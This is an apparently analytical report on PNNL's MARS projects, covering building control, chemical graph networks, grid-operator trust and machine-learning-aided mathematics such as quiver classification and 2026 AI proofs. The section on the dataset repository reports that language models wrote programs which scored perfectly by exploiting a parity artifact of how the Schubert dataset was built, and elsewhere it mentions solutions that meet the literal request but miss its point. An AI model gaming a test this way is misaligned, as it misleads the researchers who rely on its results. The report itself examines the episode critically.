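The method did much worse on a house. *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings* (Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues, 2021) used a detailed simulation of a six-zone Belgian home with a radiator in each zone and a gas boiler. The simulation tracked 286 hidden quantities in the building's structure and 41 outside influences, such as sunshine. The controller had a forecast for only one of these influences, the outdoor temperature.

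The team trained a model on data from the simulation and then trained the controller through that model, which took less than 100 seconds on a desktop computer. In tests on the learned model, the controller kept the rooms within their comfort limits at close to the lowest possible energy use. When the team connected it to the detailed simulation, it could not compensate for the differences between the simulation and the model. They published no figures for this failure and did not compare the controller with a conventional one, so the experiment is not evidence that it would save energy in a house. The results do suggest that the model's accuracy was the main obstacle.

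PNNL lists both papers on buildings as MARS publications, but both acknowledge a different PNNL investment, Physics Informed Machine Learning, so MARS deserves only part of the credit.

The need for an accurate model also limits what the researchers could prove. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2020), which does not appear on PNNL's MARS list, gives a statistical guarantee for linear systems. The developer runs simulations from m random starting states and records the share in which the system stays stable and within its limits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, then implies with confidence 1 − δ that the true share is at least the observed share minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). If all 1,000 runs succeed and δ is 0.01, then with 99 percent confidence the controller will succeed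 from at least 94.9 percent of such starting states.

This calculation requires starting states that were not used in training, but the published procedure reuses the training states. It also assumes that the model matches the real system exactly, and the house experiment failed because its model did not.

Later versions of the method are meant to tolerate more error. *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies* (2022) allows for random disturbances but still assumes a known linear model. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) tightens the limits the controller must stay within, to leave a margin for error. It applies the method to cutting electricity costs in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator.

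### Chemical knowledge in a graph network

A MARS project led by Stephen Young and colleagues built chemical knowledge into graph neural networks. These networks represent a molecule's atoms as points joined by links, and repeatedly update each atom's numbers using those of the atoms linked to it.

Many graph methods rely on a table called the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbors. For two linked atoms with values 3 and 1, it gives (3 − 1, 1 − 3) = (2, −2). The ordinary Laplacian takes no account of what kinds of atoms these are. Young and colleagues' inner product Laplacian does, through inner products, which here are rules for measuring how alike two atoms or two links are. One standard way to write such a Laplacian is

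L = A⁻¹ dᵀ B d,

where d takes the difference across each link, dᵀ is d with its rows and columns swapped, A contains the chosen similarities between atoms, and B contains those between links. If each atom and link is similar only to itself, with a value of 1, L is the ordinary Laplacian. If the two atoms in the example have a similarity of 0.5, the result becomes (4, −4), so a difference between them counts for twice as much. A chemist can also set a similarity between atoms that have no link, which is impossible in methods that only assign weights to links.

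The team applied this to estimating the potential energy of an arrangement of atoms. An existing network, SchNet, learns a description of each type of atom from data. PNNL says the new approach replaces that description with similarities based on scientific knowledge, such as electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons). This could shorten training, because the network would not have to learn known chemistry from data. But PNNL gives no accuracy or timing figures on its project page, so the benefit is unconfirmed.

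### Specialist training data

Much scientific and security knowledge is in documents and has no equation that a developer could build into a model. PNNL's *Mega AI* describes a project to develop very large foundation models of scientific knowledge that would work with several kinds of data.

Maria Glenski, a senior data scientist at PNNL, told the MARS seminar in January 2024 that general language models often do worse in narrow fields, where the vocabulary is different, and can give fluent but incorrect answers. This problem motivated the project, which compared ways of specializing a model, including training one from scratch on material from the field and further training an existing general model (fine-tuning).

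A model trained from scratch can have a vocabulary chosen for its field, so it doesn't break chemical names into meaningless fragments. But training it takes a lot of text and computing, and it may lack the general knowledge users expect. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less of both and keeps most of its general knowledge, but it also keeps the model's original vocabulary and some of its mistakes.

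Glenski's abstract does not report which approach did better. The closest MARS result comes from the nonproliferation project, where extra training on documents from the field improved answers to short factual questions. This favors fine-tuning over no specialist training, but does not show whether training from scratch would have been better.

### The Bitter Lesson

A specialist model also has to compete with general models that keep improving. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI tends to help at first, but that general methods later do better because they make better use of growing computing power. His examples included chess and speech recognition. If Sutton is right, much of the work on domain-aware learning will soon be superseded.

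Henry Kvinge accepted most of this argument in a 2025 interview with PNNL, but replied that mathematics is abstract enough to "impose minimal constraints on a system", leaving the rest to the learning algorithm. For example, the rule that temperature differences fade holds for almost any building, and the network learns how fast they fade in a particular one. The penalty on abrupt changes was a more specific guess, and it did harm when it was wrong.

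The strongest argument for building in knowledge is that data are scarce. An office building provides only one winter of data a year, and its owner won't let a program overheat the rooms to collect more. But a developer could train one model on thousands of buildings and fine-tune it for each new one, and built-in physics might then help little.

The MARS experiments can't settle this because each used a fixed amount of data. If Sutton is right, the 13 percent improvement in the Richland office should shrink as the training record grows from ten days to a year or more. Repeating the experiment with longer records would be an inexpensive way to test this.

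More recent evidence from Kvinge's own team partly supports Sutton. In July 2026 Kvinge told PNNL that the team had been surprised to find that large language models, which learn mostly from huge amounts of text and have few mathematical rules built in, often capture concepts similar to the ones people use in mathematics. But Kvinge also described strange methods and solutions that satisfied the literal request and missed its point, and concluded that human mathematicians still need to be involved. These problems are a good argument for checking a model's work but a weaker one for building knowledge into it, because developers can't write constraints against methods they can't anticipate.

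Built-in knowledge therefore looks most worthwhile for equipment with little data and well-understood physics, where a bad output could do damage. It looks least promising for general language tasks.

### What an operator can rely on

Power grid operators have to decide whether to act on a tool's advice, often quickly. Black Lightning began in 2021 to study how machine learning could fit into their work. PNNL lists two 2022 papers by Wenskovitch and colleagues under MARS. Both concern machine-learning recommendations for contingency analysis, in which operators work out in advance whether the grid could cope with losing, say, a transmission line or a generator.

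Besides the study of feature visualizations, the Black Lightning team measured how much operators trusted machine learning compared with traditional tools, tried ways to limit the damage errors do to trust, and examined how to judge whether a tool is ready for people to use.

Jessica Baweja, who presented the studies, concluded that measuring trust would help design training that encourages appropriate use. PNNL's published abstract has no participant numbers or detailed results for these studies either. It doesn't report whether operators trusted machine learning more or less than their usual tools, or which response to errors worked best, so it can't support a claim that MARS made operators' reliance on AI better justified.

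Operators can trust a tool too much. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all acts on 10 bad ones. Another operator rejects 8 of the bad recommendations and 5 of the good ones, and so acts on only 2 bad ones but does some unnecessary checking. The second operator trusts the tool less but makes better use of it. A useful study would record which recommendations operators accept as well as how much they say they trust the tool.

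The same distinction applies to mathematical guarantees. If a developer proves that a controller is stable, the operator knows that certain errors will fade as long as the model matches the equipment. The operator still has to know whether the model matches today, for example after a storm has taken out two lines. Stability also may not be the property that matters, as with the heating model that was stable but 3 degrees off. But an operator can be justified in relying on a tool without a proof if it has a long record in similar conditions and warns clearly when conditions change.

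Operators also need to know that nobody has tampered with a tool or its data. PNNL's *ARES* (Assurance of Reasoning Enabled Systems) describes a project led by Andres Marquez to trace where a model's outputs come from. The project planned to attach digital fingerprints and watermarks to outputs and check them for signs of interference while the system runs. With such a record, an operator could tell that a recommendation came from the approved model and the right sensor data, though the recommendation could still be wrong.

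## Using machine learning to do pure mathematics

In pure mathematics, a program can generate millions of exact examples, but mathematicians often don't know the rule behind them. Giant Isopod, the MARS project that Timothy Doster and Henry Kvinge led, used deep learning to look for such rules.

The researchers train a small neural network on a narrow task, such as sorting mathematical objects into classes. If the network does well, they examine how it does the task. They then turn what they find into a conjecture, a precise statement that nobody has yet proved, and try to prove it. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (Chau, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Davies and colleagues, who used it in 2021 on questions about knots and representation theory.

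PNNL justified the project by arguing that deep learning had done little for mathematics so far, even though mathematicians spend much of their time looking for patterns in complicated data. It blamed a shortage of network designs suited to mathematical questions and the difficulty of turning a standard network's output into a theorem. Kvinge repeated the premise in a MARS seminar in February 2024.

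The only publication PNNL lists under the Giant Isopod project is a 2023 workshop paper on using interpretability to characterize combinatorial structures. Two larger studies from Kvinge's team, one on quivers and one presenting a set of datasets, acknowledge MARS funding but do not mention Giant Isopod.

### Quivers and mutations

A quiver is a set of points, called vertices, with arrows between them. Two vertices may have several arrows between them, but these must all point the same way, and no arrow may lead from a vertex back to itself. Mutation turns one quiver into another. To mutate at a vertex j:

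1. For every route i → j → k, add an arrow i → k.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches j.
3. Cancel any two arrows that run in opposite directions between the same vertices.

Mutating the quiver 1 → 2 → 3 at vertex 2 adds the arrow 1 → 3, because a path runs from 1 to 3 through 2, and reverses the arrows at 2 to give 2 → 1 and 3 → 2. No arrows cancel, so the result is the triangle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. Mutating at 2 again adds 3 → 1, which cancels 1 → 3, and reversing the arrows at 2 restores the original path.

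A computer can do this with a table in which bᵢⱼ is the number of arrows from i to j, with a minus sign if they run the other way. According to the tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), mutation at k changes the sign of every entry that involves k and replaces every other entry with

bᵢⱼ + (|bᵢₖ|bₖⱼ + bᵢₖ|bₖⱼ|)/2.

In the example, b₁₃ changes from 0 to 0 + (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is the new arrow.

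Two quivers are mutation equivalent if some sequence of mutations turns one into the other. The idea comes from cluster algebras, which have links to geometry and string theory. There, the question is whether two starting points generate the same algebra. Nobody has a general method for deciding this, but for a few families mathematicians have proved short checklists that replace the search for a sequence of mutations. Type A contains every quiver equivalent to a simple path. Buan and Vatne proved in 2008 that in these quivers every cycle is a triangle with its arrows running the same way around, and no vertex has more than four arrows. They added two conditions on how triangles may meet, and the triangle in the example satisfies the full list.

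### What the network learned

In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2024) trained a graph neural network to sort quivers into six types, of which types A, D and D̃ matter here. Type D starts from a path with a fork at one end, and type D̃ starts from a path with a fork at each end. After a few mutations, a quiver may look nothing like its starting diagram.

The training set had about 70,000 quivers with up to ten vertices, and the test set had about 160,000 with eleven. The network was small, with four layers and 32 numbers for each vertex, and the team trained it on a laptop graphics chip. The best version classified 99.2 percent of the test quivers correctly. On samples of larger quivers, accuracy fell from 99.6 percent at 12 vertices to 89.1 percent at 20. A true rule would work at any size, so the network had learned an approximation. The team thought accuracy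 fell because the network had too few layers. Each layer passes information one step along the arrows, so a four-layer network can't recognize a long cycle, and some quivers differ only in their long cycles.

The team inspected type D first because they could check their findings against Vatne's 2010 proof that these quivers come in four shapes. They used PGExplainer, a second network that scores each arrow from 0 to 1 for its importance to the first network's output. In the examples they showed, the high-scoring arrows tended to be the ones that define Vatne's shapes.

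The network's training labels did not include the four shapes, but a linear classifier could distinguish the shapes with 99.7 percent accuracy using the third layer's activations.

Another test gave a less clear result. A type D quiver without its defining arrows should look like type A, so the team removed the arrows PGExplainer had highlighted from all 32,066 type D test quivers. The network relabeled 46.5 percent of them as type A, but it labeled 44.4 percent as type E and kept 8 percent in type D. He and colleagues suggested that PGExplainer had picked some of the wrong arrows and that the damaged quivers were unlike anything in the training data. There is good evidence that the activations distinguish the four shapes, but weaker evidence that the network uses this distinction to classify quivers.

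PGExplainer also highlighted arrows at the far end of type D quivers. A network has to detect whether there is a second fork at that end to separate D from D̃, so these arrows are relevant, although they seemed not to be.

### From clusters to a theorem

A type D̃ quiver can consist of two type D quivers that share a vertex or a larger type A piece. Many D̃ quivers are therefore pairs of Vatne's four shapes, which can be paired in ten ways. The researchers wanted to describe the D̃ quivers that don't fit any pair.

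When the team plotted the third layer's activations for these leftover quivers, the points formed two clear clusters. They separated the clusters with a standard program and examined quivers from each. The quivers in one cluster had a single central cycle, and those in the other had two. From this they worked out eight more shapes, six with one central cycle and two with two.

They then proved that the ten pairs and the eight new shapes make up all of type D̃. They showed how to mutate each shape into a standard D̃ quiver, so every listed shape belongs to the type. Next they checked, case by case, that mutating a listed shape at any vertex produces another listed shape. Since every D̃ quiver comes from the standard one by mutations, the list is complete.

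After the team circulated its manuscript, the mathematician Pavel Tumarkin pointed out that Henrich had already proved the theorem in 2011, in somewhat different language. In 2025, PNNL reported that an algorithm had helped "rediscover a challenging result in algebraic combinatorics". It did not name the theorem, but almost certainly meant this one. Chau and colleagues also count Vatne's theorem as a rediscovery, but the researchers knew that theorem from the start.

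Henrich found the result first, which makes it less valuable to mathematics, but the study is still a fair test of the method because the team didn't know the answer. The network sorted the examples, and people recognized what the two clusters had in common, listed the shapes and wrote the proof. The team acknowledges that a mathematician could conceivably have found the same shapes by working through mutations by hand, though this would have been more tedious. Nobody measured how much time the network saved.

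### Nine datasets for making conjectures

Chau and colleagues released the Algebraic Combinatorics Dataset Repository so that others could try the same approach. Combinatorics is the study of discrete objects such as graphs and permutations (orderings of a list), and algebraic combinatorics studies those that arise in abstract algebra. Each of the nine datasets pairs a broad mathematical question with a prediction task and a large set of examples, up to 10 million.

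Two of the nine datasets cover classic results for which mathematicians have a step-by-step rule. A researcher can train a network on these and see whether it finds the known rule or a different one. Another dataset concerns mHeight, a number calculated from a permutation. Gaetz and Gao used mHeight in 2023 to settle an old conjecture. The other six datasets concern open problems.

For most of the open problems here, mathematicians can already compute answers. For example, each permutation has a Schubert polynomial. The polynomials for the permutations 213 and 132 are x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and their product, x₁² + x₁x₂, is the sum of the polynomials for 312 and 231. The number of times each Schubert polynomial occurs in such a product is called a structure constant. Here the constants are 1 for 312 and 231 and 0 for every other permutation. A computer can work out any small case, but mathematicians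 want a rule that gives each constant by counting some set of objects, which would explain why the constants are never negative.

The repository gives the following baseline scores for six of the tasks at the largest size tested. The plain network has the simple layers described at the start of this report, and a transformer is the design most language models use.

| What the model predicts | Always giving the commonest answer | Plain network | Transformer |
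|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 50.1% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| Whether a table of numbers labels a generator of a certain cluster algebra | 50.0% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| A quiver's mutation class, out of seven | 17.7% | 86.5% | 92.9% |
| Whether one grid path comes directly above another in an ordering | 66.5% | 98.6% | 86.2% |
| Whether a table of numbers is a valid "weaving pattern" | 85.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
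| mHeight | 94.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All but the last are open problems. Small networks also did well on the sixth open problem, which concerns the coefficients of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, another family indexed by permutations. They did badly on the two classic results, and on one they did no better than guessing the average. A task's difficulty for a network evidently has little to do with how hard the mathematics was for people.

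A high score can also mean very little. On mHeight, language models wrote programs that scored 94.2 percent, the same as a program that always answers 0.

Chau and colleagues asked two OpenAI language models, o1-mini and GPT-4o, to write 100 short programs for predicting the constants in the Schubert dataset, and some of the programs were right every time. The researchers read the code and found that it exploited the way they had built the dataset. They had made examples with a constant of 0 by taking examples with a nonzero constant and swapping two entries in one of the three permutations. A permutation's length is the number of pairs that are out of order, so 213, 132 and 312 have a total length of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Swapping the first two entries of 312 gives 132 and lowers the total to 3. Any such swap changes whether the total is even or odd, so a program could tell zero from nonzero without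 using any facts about Schubert polynomials.

The team has since fixed the dataset. The episode shows why Kvinge worries about accidental patterns in data. It also shows an advantage of programs over networks, because anyone who can read code could see the trick, whereas in a network it would have been hidden in the weights. The language models also introduced the use of length, a standard idea in the field, although neither the prompt nor the data mentioned it.

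### The general-purpose proofs of 2026

Giant Isopod's premise was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem more than 50 years old (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions and that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

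djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls the best systems superhuman at finding such solutions. Counterexamples, single cases that break a conjecture, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results, according to Leech and colleagues. Most of the results were general proofs.

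PNNL was also largely wrong about what was limiting deep learning. The models that wrote these proofs are general-purpose systems without the specialized designs that Giant Isopod set out to develop, and nobody had to understand their inner workings first. People or computers can check the proofs, so a mathematician can rely on the result without knowing how the model found it.

However, these counts measure success at problems that people had already stated. Giant Isopod targeted the earlier stage, when a mathematician has examples but no conjecture. Kvinge told PNNL (2025) that AI benchmarks in mathematics had mostly neglected this stage. The 2026 results don't show how well general models would do at that stage.

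None of the repository's six open problems appears to have been solved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list drawn from the October release, includes work on whether a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial depends only on a certain ordering of permutations, but the repository's problem is to better understand the coefficients. None of the list's combinatorics headings mentions Schubert constants, quiver mutation or weaving patterns. In November, *Two-row Schur times Schubert via parallel classes of positroid varieties* (2026) gave a counting rule for Schubert constants when one of the two polynomials is of a simple kind, but still called the general case a major open problem. It isn't clear whether anyone has seriously tried the strongest models on these problems.

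### Insight as well as answers

In July 2026 Kvinge told PNNL that a tool should solve a problem in a way that makes a mathematician think "I never thought about it in that way before". Many mathematicians share this view. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone.

Some of the 2026 proofs support Kvinge's view. Mathematicians learned little from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, according to Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The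 Lean code makes the theorem certain, but it is too long for anyone to learn why the theorem is true by reading it.

Other proofs do offer insight. The mathematician Noga Alon told Howlett that the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was surprisingly short. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a favorite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, another field. Sauer was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Kvinge was asking for this kind of connection, and the system that produced it was not designed to explain itself.

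In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, and gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central. Aaronson adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI if they were happy to.

Kvinge is right that an answer is different from an insight, but insight doesn't have to come from inspecting a neural network. A mathematician can learn more easily from a readable proof than from 32 numbers per vertex, and PNNL itself calls reverse engineering networks laborious. The method looks most useful when mathematicians are looking for a rule and have many examples but no conjecture. Even then, they could instead have a language model write candidate rules as code.

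### Successor work on language models

Kvinge's team has since turned to language models, with money from later PNNL investments. It maintains OpenConjecture, a growing database of several thousand unproved conjectures. Users try to prove or refute these conjectures, a task that suits the new general models better than forming conjectures from examples, as users of the MARS repository do.

At a 2025 machine-learning workshop, the team also presented a study of what it calls mathematical world models, the general rules and context that a language model might use when it does mathematics. The researchers examined the models' internal computations to see, for instance, whether a model represents whole numbers in order, as people do on a number line. Kvinge also asks whether a model that has learned 7 + 3 = 10 uses the fact that 3 + 7 must give the same answer, or has learned that fact but doesn't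 use it.

Kvinge told PNNL that the models' stranger methods arise because a language model can memorize a vast number of solutions, so it has less need to find a general rule. People have limited memories and need simple rules, such as long division, that work for every number.
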